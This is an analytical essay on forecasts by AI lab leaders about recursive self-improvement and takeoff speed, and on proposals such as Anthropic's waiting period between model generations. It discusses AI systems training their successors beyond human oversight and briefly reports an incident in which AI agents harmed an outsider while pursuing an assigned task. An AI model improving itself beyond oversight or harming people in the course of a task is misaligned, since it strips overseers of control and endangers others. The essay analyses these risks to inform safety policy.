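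Amodei had answered a version of this objection in 2024. Biologists often told him that AI could analyse data but couldn't produce more or better data. He replied that he meant a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, runs them through robots or human assistants and invents new ways to measure things, rather than a tool for analysing data. The drugs now failing in Phase II came from much narrower systems, so their failure doesn't refute his forecast, though it does show that finding more candidates isn't enough. The kind of AI he described has no comparable record yet.

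Trials also limit how much researchers can do in parallel. Testing ten times as many drugs takes about ten times as many patients, doctors and hospitals, unless each trial becomes smaller. Bijan Salehizadeh, an investor at NaviMed Capital, told Primack and Rychlewski that the biggest costs are in late-stage trials, which can involve hundreds or thousands of sites around the world. He feared that AI would help with statistics and paperwork but not with finding sites and enrolling patients. Robert Nelsen of Arch Venture Partners was more hopeful, but he said the industry first needed more data and faster regulation.

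Amodei's answer to this depends on AI finding drugs that work far better than today's. Those drugs would need smaller trials, fail less often and win approval sooner. If AI mainly finds more drugs of the present kind, the queue for trials will get longer. Pfizer's chief scientist, Chris Boshoff, has the more modest goal of doubling the number of promising drugs that the company can successfully test in late-stage studies. He says AI is already helping, but gradually. "This isn't solved in a day by AI", he said, as quoted by Newsroom America.

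Anthropic has responded by going into the drug business, hiring biologists and buying biotech companies. *Anthropic's Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the best way to deal with the bottlenecks is to "get deeply involved in real drug programs". An 89% cut in review time makes reviewing about nine times faster, close to Amodei's factor of ten. But if document review took up a tenth of a seven-year testing programme, the cut would save about seven and a half months. A drug that worked well enough to need only a one-year trial would save six years.

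## Why did Anthropic's leaders move from predicting speed to asking for a speed limit?

Unlike medical research, which has to wait for patients, AI research needs only computers and people to direct them, and AI may soon replace the people. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told the Guardian in December 2025 that sometime between 2027 and 2030 humanity would have to decide whether to let AI systems train their own successors. Landymore reports in *Anthropic's Chief Scientist Says We're Rapidly Approaching the Moment* that Kaplan called this the "ultimate risk" and thought an intelligence explosion could follow. He was optimistic about keeping AI aligned with human interests, but less so "once no one's involved in the process". He granted that progress might stall, though he didn't expect it to.

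Kaplan treated full RSI as a choice, so a company could choose to hand over the work late or slowly. But one company can't make that choice for its rivals, and most of what Anthropic's leaders wrote over the next year is about that problem.

### Clark's odds

In May 2026 Kaplan's fellow co-founder Jack Clark wrote in *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) that there was a 60% or greater chance that by the end of 2028 a frontier model would be able to train its own successor with no human involvement. He gave 30% for 2027 and didn't expect it in 2026.

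Clark argued that AI research is mostly engineering. A few ideas, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, changed the field, but they came years apart. In between, researchers make a system bigger, see what breaks, fix it and repeat. He thought AI could already do much or all of this work. An AI with no original ideas could therefore still improve itself, though more slowly than one that had them.

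He chose 2028 over 2027 because he thought some originality was necessary and AI had shown little of it. That reason has since weakened. By November, OpenAI's Pachocki was writing of a model that had begun to produce groundbreaking mathematics, though originality in mathematics may not carry over to AI research. AI also trailed humans in more ordinary work. When AI agents tried to improve small language models in spring 2026, the best agents' versions scored 25% to 28% on a set of tests, compared with 51% for the versions human researchers had made.

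Clark wrote that if his forecast for 2028 failed, this would reveal "some fundamental deficiency" in current methods, which people would have to fix with a new idea. So he thought current methods would either achieve what he forecast within about two and a half years or probably never achieve it.

Clark's forecast includes a date but not how fast the successors would improve, so it isn't a forecast of takeoff speed. In Axios' *Intelligence explosion*, he said that "if anything, the speed will accelerate further". That week the Anthropic Institute, the research arm he heads, used the term "intelligence explosion" in a published agenda and asked how to run a "fire drill" for one, an exercise to test how company leaders, boards and governments would make decisions.

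He also gave a reason why speed would be dangerous. Suppose a method for aligning AI is 99.9% accurate each time one generation builds the next. After 50 generations the accuracy has fallen to 95%, and after 500 to about 61%. This assumes that errors accumulate and nobody corrects them. People can correct them if they have enough time between generations, but a fast takeoff doesn't leave them enough.

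### Three futures

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Clark wrote with his colleague Marina Favaro in June 2026, describes three scenarios based partly on internal data about how much of the company's work its AI was already doing.

| Future | Who directs the research | What limits the pace | Anthropic's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trend stalls | People | A missing idea, or too few chips and too little electricity | Unlikely |
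| Gains compound | People, with AI doing most of the work | How fast people can choose goals and check results | Where the evidence points |
| Full RSI | AI | Computing power, and how fast AI finds more efficient methods | Plausible |

Anthropic thought a stall unlikely because every ability it could measure had kept rising along the same kind of curve. That is reasonable evidence about the next year or so, but an S-shaped curve also looks exponential before it levels off. Anthropic expected large changes even if progress stalled, because most firms had barely begun to use existing AI. It suggested that a company of 100 people could increasingly do the work of 1,000, and might do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000 if gains compounded.

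The middle future is in slight tension with Clark's estimate a month earlier that full RSI was more likely than not by the end of 2028. They are consistent if gains compound under human direction for a couple of years before AI takes over directing the work. Anthropic's AI was already writing code faster than people could review it, which is the kind of limit the company expected in the meantime.

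Amdahl's law applies to full RSI as well. AI might redesign itself at the speed of its computers, but it couldn't observe decades of a drug's effects in less than decades, hold an election before the constitution allows one, or "turn a stranger into an old friend in a weekend". Anthropic concluded that for most people these bottlenecks would still set the pace of life. This extends Amodei's argument about biology to everything else. The argument is less reassuring about oversight, because legislatures and courts are among the institutions that would stay slow.

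Anthropic said it would probably slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It thought that if one lab stopped alone, that would mainly change which lab was ahead. Verification would be hard, since a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he didn't think it was "a genuine call to slow down". He had some reason for doubt, since in February Anthropic had dropped its central safety pledge, never to train a system unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate (Fortune, 2026).

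### Why slow down now and not in 2023?

By September, Amodei no longer wanted to wait for everyone else before acting. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He feared that progress could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems. The second was the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, which he took as a warning of what more capable but equally misaligned agents might do.

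He had forecast this acceleration in January, when he wrote that the feedback loop was gaining speed. METR later estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, which supports his forecast that progress would speed up, though people can disagree about whether a doubling is "drastic". His forecast had changed less than his view of what to do about it.

Amodei still thought the pause proposed in a 2023 open letter had made little sense. He asked what researchers would have done with the time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them for alignment risks would have been like learning human psychology from "experiments on bacteria". The models of 2026 could do both, which made them an excellent source of evidence about how alignment fails. He thought spending an extra year or two on alignment before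 models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

Altman and Scott Alexander had made much the same argument in 2023. It is a decent argument, but it can always justify waiting another year, because next year's models will be even more instructive. Someone who accepts it has to judge when the models have become too dangerous to keep waiting, and in 2026 Amodei judged that they had. A critic can fairly reply that institutions also need practice at slowing down and could have started practising on chatbots.

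His plan had three parts, which he thought need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this at once, whatever others did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. This would need government help, because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.
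3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The only part of the proposal that Anthropic could carry out alone doesn't slow anything. Evaluators make it possible to verify a slowdown, and Anthropic had said in June that such verification was missing. Amodei stressed that progress would "still seem fast".

### A waiting period for new models

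Eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei turned the plan into proposals for a law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, listed five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and the government can block a model that poses an unacceptable risk, even inside the company.
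3. Evaluators work inside every frontier company.
4. A speed limit prevents full RSI.
5. Regulators pace the frontier itself. In the words that Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes, they would block models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security".

Dario Amodei wanted a federal law mainly to set minimum requirements that states could add to, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. He also opposed letting companies use compliance to protect themselves from lawsuits.

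The speed limit is the most original of the five. Companies have long used AI for harmless jobs such as writing code that filters training data, so a law has to distinguish these from full RSI. Amodei suggested doing this with a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen the period.

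A fixed wait between models directly limits the speed of the feedback loop. If each model takes 20% less time to build than the last, the building times add up to a finite total. Adding 90 days to every round removes that limit on the total, and a chain of models can then go through at most about four generations a year, however clever they become, compared with about 26 if the wait is 14 days.

The rule has gaps. It doesn't limit how much better each generation is, and a lab can keep working with its previous model while the new one waits. Someone also has to decide which models are different enough to count as a new generation, and a company could release many small improvements instead of one large one.

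These gaps may explain why the estimated benefit is modest. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used a model of AI progress built by his group, the AI Futures Project. He assumed that a wait of 60 to 90 days began in January 2027 and covered even incremental improvements. In the median result, the wait delayed full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He stressed that both figures were very uncertain.

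### What Anthropic did on its own

Anthropic adopted a 14-day version "as an experiment". For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. It had also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve alignment and the security of its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). No incident prompted the delay. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), the company used the time to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues, and would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

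Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, dangerous capabilities were delayed by a median of two to three days because other research continued, though he thought that estimate was slightly too low. The figures measure different things. A product that ships six weeks late can lose customers to a rival even if the research behind it has barely slowed.

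Outsiders also can't easily tell whether Anthropic gave up anything. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered if the company had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone would blow the whistle on a fake pause. The embedded evaluators could settle the question if Anthropic lets them publish what they find.

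Still, Anthropic said it had delayed the model because its alignment and security fell short of what the company now required. The pledge Anthropic dropped in February would have required a similar delay, but the company now decides case by case.

### Is 14 days worth anything?

Two days later, the mathematician Olle Häggström calculated how much extra time this would give in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He assumed that there would be six more generations of Claude between RSI taking off and Anthropic losing the ability to stop its AI, and that all progress would cease during each wait. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, but he now thought 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50.

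The table applies the same arithmetic to the longer wait that Amodei wants in law, and sets it beside Lifland's medians.

| Waiting period | Six waits added together | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | 360 to 540 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

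Amodei had said in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Two weeks per model is far less than that by either method. The legal version reaches two weeks only if everything stops during the wait, an assumption Häggström made to be generous.

Amodei called the 14-day wait a "first small step" that Anthropic might lengthen. He said that even a short wait stops a new model from going straight to work on its successor. Lifland wanted a much longer wait but agreed that practising the technique was useful. A company that has never kept its best model away from its own researchers will learn something by trying, such as which uses count as capability research and who tries to get round the rule.

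The other part of Amodei's case is what he calls a "race to the top", in which one company adopts a safety practice and competition for staff and customers pushes others to copy it. There is some evidence for this, since Altman promised in September to match the commitment on evaluators. But evaluators barely slow a company down. It is less clear that rivals would copy a measure designed to slow them down, and Anthropic itself chose 14 days when Amodei was recommending at least 60. Häggström objected that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whether or not its competitors follow.

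### The case against slowing at all

The opposite criticism is that a careful lab that slows down makes everyone less safe by letting a careless one take the lead. Anthropic made this point in June, and it is why Amodei still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". Roger Dearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, argued that if things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds the most advanced AI quickly, and only a 60% chance when a rival does, then Anthropic would lower the chance of a good outcome by stopping alone.

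The conclusion follows from the numbers, but the numbers are invented, and every lab can believe it is the careful one. The example also treats the rival's behaviour as fixed. If stopping alone shocked governments into acting, as Häggström hopes, the 60% would rise. The argument is about stopping, so it is only a weak objection to a two-week wait. If Lifland is right that such measures take only days or weeks, they can't give anyone much of a lead either.

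The objection about China has more force against the slowdown of a year or two that Amodei wants. He estimated that the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so a slowdown that long could use up all of it. According to the summary in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he answers that the United States has room for reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back, including three chip bills that he supports. Lifland drew a different conclusion from the same short lead. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown, which no country could manage alone, and he would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that an offer to negotiate was serious.

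## Do Google DeepMind's leaders expect a sudden jump or a steady climb?

Demis Hassabis has usually given later dates for AGI than Dario Amodei. Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) summarises a conversation at Davos on 20 January 2026 in which the two compared forecasts. Amodei thought AI might be better than people at everything in one to two years. Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, kept to his earlier forecast of a 50% chance that a system with all human cognitive abilities would exist by the end of the decade.

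Hassabis expects what follows to be enormous but not instant. In August 2025 he told the Guardian that the change would be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution and maybe ten times faster. If the Industrial Revolution took about a century, this change would take about a decade, which would be a slow takeoff, although the rate of change would be a hundred times higher. But the comparison is about society, so AI itself could still improve suddenly early in that decade, with everything else taking longer to change.

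### The missing ingredients

At Davos, according to a machine-generated transcript from the World Economic Forum, Hassabis said there might be "one or two missing ingredients". He thought coming up with a new question or theory was much harder for AI than solving a problem already posed. He also mentioned continual learning (the ability to keep acquiring skills after training) and world models (which let an AI simulate how its surroundings will behave). In other interviews he has added long-term planning.

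AI's recent successes in mathematics don't show that he was wrong. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a DeepMind paper on the path to artificial superintelligence, mentions an AI-built proof about the equations of fluid flow, but people had posed that problem long before. The paper also reports a fairly broad consensus that current methods won't reach human-level AGI without additions such as continual learning.

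Missing breakthroughs delay the start of a takeoff, but they could make it more abrupt, because a compute overhang could build up in the meantime. AI would also keep improving at everything that doesn't need the missing breakthroughs. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5 times a year and spending on hardware about 2.5 times. At the combined rate of 3.75 times a year, roughly 740 times as much computing power would be available if a breakthrough came five years late. I. J. Good made a similar point in 1959. He thought a mechanical brain would probably be of little use until it was near the critical size, so there would be "only a very short transition period" between having no very good machines and having a great many.

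The argument has two weak points. Investors may not keep multiplying their spending for five years if AI lacks something essential, and without that spending the overhang would be much smaller. The breakthrough might also come gradually. For continual learning, DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg has suggested storing new information in a searchable memory and later training it back into the model. A lab could introduce a crude version of that and improve it over several years. At Davos, Hassabis mentioned the missing ingredients only to explain why AGI might take longer, and didn't say how suddenly things would change once somebody found them.

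### Can the loop close where answers are hard to check?

Amodei expected AGI sooner because he counted on recursive self-improvement. He thought models might be doing most or all of a software engineer's work within six to twelve months. He granted that AI couldn't speed up some parts of the loop, such as making chips or training a model, but found it very hard to see how the whole process could take longer than a few years.

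Hassabis could see the self-improvement loop working in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. In chemistry or physics, someone may have to run an experiment to check it. If testing a program takes a minute and testing a compound takes a week, an AI gets about 10,000 corrections in coding for every one in chemistry. Hassabis called fully closing the loop "an unknown" and said that doing so in some fields might take AGI itself. He also counts working robots as part of AGI, and their hardware could limit how fast AI improves itself.

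A defender of Amodei could reply that the loop doesn't need chemistry, because an AI could first become a far better AI researcher and then turn to the natural sciences. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether AI research is easy to check. Some of it is, since a lab can quickly see whether code runs or a training method saves money. It is much harder to tell whether a new model is more intelligent in general, which Genewein and colleagues call the "Evaluation Problem". Nobody has a fast, reliable measure of general intelligence that works beyond human level, and without one, they write, self-improvement may stall or degenerate. A lab could end up with models that are better only at its tests. This problem is a better reason to doubt a fast takeoff than the difficulty of testing chemicals.

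Both men said that AI systems that build AI were something to watch over the following year. Hassabis added that the field would need the other breakthroughs if self-improvement didn't "deliver the goods" on its own, so he was not certain that AGI required them.

He also said that a slightly slower pace than even he predicted might be good for society, though it would require coordination. Amodei said he preferred Hassabis's timelines but that the United States couldn't slow down while its adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace. He argued that if the United States stopped selling them chips, the race would be between himself and Hassabis, and he was confident the two of them could work that out. Eight months later he called for the industry to slow down, starting with measures that didn't depend on China.

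### Legg's two kinds of AGI

Legg, now DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, divides AGI into two stages in the December 2025 Google DeepMind podcast *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*. "Minimal AGI" can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. To test for it, he would first give the AI a large set of tasks on which typical human performance is known. If it passed them all, a team would spend a month or two looking for any ordinary mental task it still failed. "Full AGI" can do everything human minds have achieved, including developing new theories in physics and composing great symphonies.

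Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after it. If takeoff starts at minimal AGI, his forecast implies that AI would need at least three years just to match the most gifted people. He also expected progress to be uneven. AI already spoke far more languages than any person, but it had trouble counting the lines that met at a point in a diagram.

He expected AI to go on to superintelligence but did not say how quickly, much as he had declined to give odds in 2011. He expected this because he thought human intelligence was nowhere near the physical limit. The brain runs on about 20 watts and sends signals at about 30 metres per second, while a data centre can use 200 megawatts and send signals at the speed of light. Both figures are about ten million times higher. This is a good argument that machines can go far beyond people, but it is little help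 in predicting when, because a data centre has those advantages whether or not anyone knows how to build AGI in it.

*From AGI to ASI*, of which Legg is one of 14 authors, treats takeoff speed as an open question. It estimates that effective computing power, which includes gains from better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. If each equal step in ability takes ten times as much computing power, AI climbs one step a year. If ability grows in proportion to computing power, it also grows tenfold a year. Self-improvement could make growth faster still, or it could fizzle out. In the paper's view, AGI may bring a series of transformations, and the usual picture of a single great change could be wrong.

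In September 2026 Legg disagreed with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had announced that AGI was here. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese report on a Financial Times article, says he doubted that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra met even OpenAI's own definition. He still gave minimal AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028 and called progress "very, very fast". He also said that capability must not get ahead of safety, and thought Amodei's proposal to slow down was worth considering.

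### What DeepMind's safety plan assumes

In DeepMind's plan for safety research, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) rely on the assumption that AI's general abilities won't make large jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow fairly gradually. They call this "approximate continuity". If they are right, researchers can test their methods on each system and find mistakes before systems become much stronger.

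The paper says explicitly that the assumption puts no limit on how fast AI could progress in calendar time. If automated research cut the time needed for a tenfold increase in inputs from a year to a month, AI would pass through the same stages, but researchers would have a twelfth of the time to study each one. DeepMind proposes to deal with this by having AI do more of the safety research too, which helps only if AI speeds up safety work as much as it speeds up everything else. A month before the paper, OpenAI had also described progress as continuous, but without saying how fast it might be.

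The paper also considers it plausible that automated research will start a runaway feedback loop. To explain when this would happen, it uses a model from economics:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here A is the efficiency of AI software and I is the research effort going into it. β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and θ is a constant. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run. I then rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β).

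If λ exceeds β by 0.2, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by about 15% and progress accelerates, which the paper calls "foom". If λ is 0.2 below β, each doubling lowers the growth rate by about 13% and progress slows, which it calls "fizzle". The paper finds the evidence for foom mixed, but strong enough that DeepMind should plan for it. It also cites a 2023 model by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which AI takes a median of three years to go from being able to automate 20% of human cognitive work to nearly all of it.

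The plan assumes that the current approach to building AI will continue. If a new one replaces it, the paper says, DeepMind will have to "fundamentally reconsider" its plan. This assumption is compatible with Hassabis's view that breakthroughs are missing, because the paper defines the current approach broadly enough to include new algorithms, and *From AGI to ASI* treats continual learning as an extension of it.

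But continual learning could still cause problems for the plan. Shah and colleagues warn that a model that learns a great deal while in use might change its abilities and behaviour so much that its safety training no longer works. They have put off studying this risk because current models can't yet learn so powerfully, but the breakthrough that Hassabis is waiting for could bring it about.

### Hassabis moves his date

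Two months after changing jobs, Hassabis told the Wall Street Journal that AGI would arrive within two to three years. 程 (2026) quotes him as saying that his date keeps getting closer, in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, a Chinese article whose title means, in part, that he has changed his story on AGI. He had not relaxed his definition of AGI. In February he had proposed an "Einstein test", in which an AI that knows only the science of 1900 and earlier must work out what Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity.

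| Stage | What the AI must be able to do | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Legg's minimal AGI | What people can typically do | 50% chance by 2028 |
| Legg's full AGI | Everything the best human minds have done | Three to six years later |
| Hassabis's AGI | Everything the human brain can do, including original discovery | In January 2026, 50% chance by the end of the decade; in October, two to three years |

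What Hassabis calls AGI is close to what Legg calls full AGI. If minimal AGI arrives in 2028, Legg's forecast puts full AGI in 2031 to 2034. Hassabis now expects it sooner, between late 2028 and late 2029. Legg's forecast implies that AI will take three to six years to go from ordinary to exceptional human ability. If Legg is right about minimal AGI and Hassabis is right about full AGI, it will take about a year or less.

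In the same interview Hassabis said it was completely wrong to regulate something that people don't yet fully understand, because bad regulation does more harm than no regulation. In January he had wanted international minimum safety standards and a slightly slower pace. The two positions are compatible if he objects only to the laws currently proposed. But a shorter timeline leaves less time to understand the technology before regulating it.

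### Is AI already speeding up Google's progress?

Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs Google DeepMind, told the Financial Times in an interview published on 29 November that recursive self-improvement had contributed to the lab's recent progress. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called it a "major factor", while Faridi's *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses "significant factor". Both are paraphrases, so neither adjective should be given much weight.

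He meant RSI in the weak sense. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI helps Google's researchers design models, tune their settings, generate training data and find bugs, but that Kavukcuoglu did not go as far as saying the loop runs on its own. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. These offered different trade-offs between speed and depth and were not successive generations, so the quick releases alone don't show that AI's abilities were rising faster.

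In October, however, Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. Both claims can be true, because AI can contribute a lot to progress without making it faster than before. Suppose AI research becomes a third harder in a year, and AI tools let the lab do a third more of it. The pace of progress stays the same, but without the tools it would have fallen by a quarter. Kavukcuoglu could then fairly call AI a major factor in the gains, even though the company measured no acceleration. The work might also have sped up after the company took those measurements, but a large change would have had to happen within a few weeks.

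The two accounts are harder to reconcile for Gemini 4 Argon, one of the four models. In October the company attributed Argon's unusually high score to more computing power and investment in the organisation. Kavukcuoglu may have been adding a cause that the report left out, or giving a more exciting explanation of the same results. Outsiders can't tell which without a figure for AI's contribution, so his remark is weak evidence that a takeoff has begun.

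He also said that people would still oversee the process, which would rule out full RSI at Google. This would slow AI's self-improvement more if people had to check every important change than if they only approved each finished model, since AI could do everything between those approvals at its own speed.

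## What do the heads of xAI, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese labs say?

The heads of the other large AI companies have said a lot about how fast AI is advancing, but less about why. The table shows where four of them stand on whether AI has begun to improve itself, whether it could do so without people, and whether anyone should limit it.

| Leader | Has the loop begun? | Can it run without people? | Should anyone limit it? |
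|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | Implies that it has | No clear statement | Yes, through a slower pace and reviews by competitors |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Yes, slowly | No clear statement | Each lab should limit itself |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft | Microsoft is pursuing it | Yes, and nobody knows how to control the result | Yes, by restricting what kind of AI companies build |
| Eddie Wu, Alibaba | No, it belongs to a later stage | Yes, eventually | No clear statement |

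Someone who answers "yes" to the first question may mean only the weak sense of RSI. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, points out in Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) that developers have for years used each generation of models to write code for the next.

### Musk's singularity

Musk has mostly announced the singularity in one-line posts on X. In early 2026 he described Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as "Just the very early stages of the singularity" (Fortune, 2026). In July he replied "We are in the Singularity" to a post about recent advances, including the Hugging Face attack (Quiroz-Gutierrez). On 22 November he wrote that "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived", according to a news report copied to a forum in *Welcome to the Singularity* (srmanuel, 2026). He also welcomed readers to the singularity because Tesla's new self-driving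 software was supposedly 25 times safer.

These are assertions, and neither a safer car nor a website full of chatbots is evidence that AI is building better AI. In the Moltbook post, Musk added that humanity uses much less than a billionth of the Sun's power. That is true, but like Legg's comparison of brains with data centres, it shows only that there is room for growth.

Musk came closest to offering evidence in late November, when he answered "Yes" to a video whose author asked whether the singularity had arrived. RT en Español's *Elon Musk coincide* (2026), from the Russian state broadcaster, reports that the video counted 333 mathematical problems solved since 1880, 149 of them in 2026. The average through 2025 was a little over one a year. The count depends on which problems the author included, but such an enormous jump suggests that AI became good enough to work through a large backlog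 of old problems. Once the backlog is gone, the yearly count could fall even if AI keeps getting better, so it is a poor measure of whether AI's own improvement is accelerating.

Musk was more specific at Davos in January 2026. ForkLog's *Musk Predicts Optimus Launch and AGI Emergence by 2026* quotes him as saying that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of the year, and no later than 2027, and that it would be smarter than all of humanity by 2030 or 2031. He was in effect forecasting a slow takeoff lasting three to five years.

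Musk's dates don't require progress to accelerate. Amodei's "country of geniuses" would do the thinking of 10 million to 100 million people, so it would have to be 80 to 800 times as large to match all 8 billion. That would take two to three years at the tenfold yearly growth in effective computing power that DeepMind's researchers estimate, if all the growth went into running more copies. This calculation counts only the quantity of thinking, and Musk offered none of his own.

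Musk told the Economist in the summer of 2026 that the heads of the major labs should meet to discuss safety, and that competitors should get a week or two to review one another's new models. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, quotes him explaining that government officials may lack the technical understanding to judge a model, while rivals have the knowledge and an incentive to find faults. However, rivals also have an incentive to exaggerate the faults, or to go easy on a company that will soon review them.

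On 12 September Musk quoted Amodei's essay on pacing and added "Dario is right". Berkowitz (2026) writes in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that this was a shock because Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. But Musk signed the 2023 open letter asking for a pause, the same year he founded xAI.

### Zuckerberg's "glimpses"

In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a short letter dated 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that over the previous few months Meta had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves". He called the improvement "slow for now, but undeniable" and said that superintelligence was in sight. (Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, doubted that the industry's main approach could lead there.)

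Zuckerberg gave no example or measurement, so nobody outside Meta could check the improvement he called "undeniable". Al-Sibai, writing for Futurism, thought the claim was either false, a very generous reading of the situation, or a sign that Meta was closer to profound change than almost anyone realised. The second seems most likely, because any lab whose AI helps write its training code could make the same claim. "For now" implies that the improvement will speed up, but Zuckerberg didn't explain why it would.

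Most of the letter is about who should have superintelligence. Zuckerberg wanted everyone to have a personal one. He said rivals wanted to automate all valuable work centrally and leave humanity living on "a dole of its output". Like Altman's hope in 2015 that many AIs would hold off a bad one, Zuckerberg's plan depends on takeoff speed. If AI improves slowly, the version in a customer's glasses may be nearly as good as the best one inside Meta. In a fast takeoff, the internal system could be far ahead by the time the company releases anything.

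By September 2026 Zuckerberg was arguing against a coordinated slowdown. *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls* (Kitson, 2026) quotes him as writing, "People won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them". He thinks competition and legal liability give each company enough reason to build safely on its own, according to CNA's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely* (2026). Later that month he said companies could pause development over safety concerns, according to The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026). Nvidia's Jensen Huang also thinks market forces are enough and no new laws are needed.

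Unlike the letter, this is an argument, and part of it is right. OpenAI's pause that same month showed that a lab can stop without waiting for the others. But customers mainly punish a company when its AI fails them, and in the Hugging Face attack the models harmed an outsider while pursuing their assigned task. Liability covers such harm only up to what the company can pay.

Another problem is that customers can reject a model only after its release, while recursive self-improvement happens inside the lab, where a new model may already be working on its successor. Musk's review by competitors would also miss this if rivals saw only finished models. Amodei's waiting period is meant to fill that gap.

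### Suleyman's bounded superintelligence

Microsoft's earlier contract with OpenAI had barred it from pursuing AGI. After the two companies renegotiated, Suleyman set up a team to build what he calls "humanist superintelligence", meaning AI that is extremely capable in particular fields, has limited autonomy and always remains subordinate to people. Suleyman (2025), in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, gave a proper argument for it:

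1. An unbounded superintelligence is designed to keep getting smarter than people.
2. People would therefore have to contain and align it again and again, forever.
3. Every lab, start-up and government would have to manage this, including the careless ones.
4. Nobody he had met had a reassuring answer to how they could.

He concluded that companies should build systems for specific problems, which would be easier to control. His example was MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that solved 85% of a medical journal's difficult diagnostic cases, compared with about 20% for human doctors.

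The argument is strongest against giving one system every ability and unrestricted freedom to act. It is weaker against an intelligence explosion, because AI research is a specific field, and an AI that was superhuman only at designing AI would satisfy Good's argument. The medical example also doesn't show that narrow products can work without general intelligence, since MAI-DxO directs general-purpose language models.

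On the day he announced the team, Suleyman said that performance gains would come from recursive self-improvement (RSI), adding "we are also pursuing RSI, and we should". But in a companion article, *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he rejected a system that can "endlessly improve and run away with itself". These positions are compatible if people control each round of improvement. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) reports that he found the balance "a difficult one to manage", for instance when deciding how far to let AI learn on its own.

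He rejected the idea of a race to AGI, but he told Axios "We are accelerationists" and wanted technology to advance as fast as possible within constraints. In his essay, he conceded that developers of less safe AI may be able to move faster. He thought addressing this would take coordination between companies and governments, but he didn't propose a specific limit on speed.

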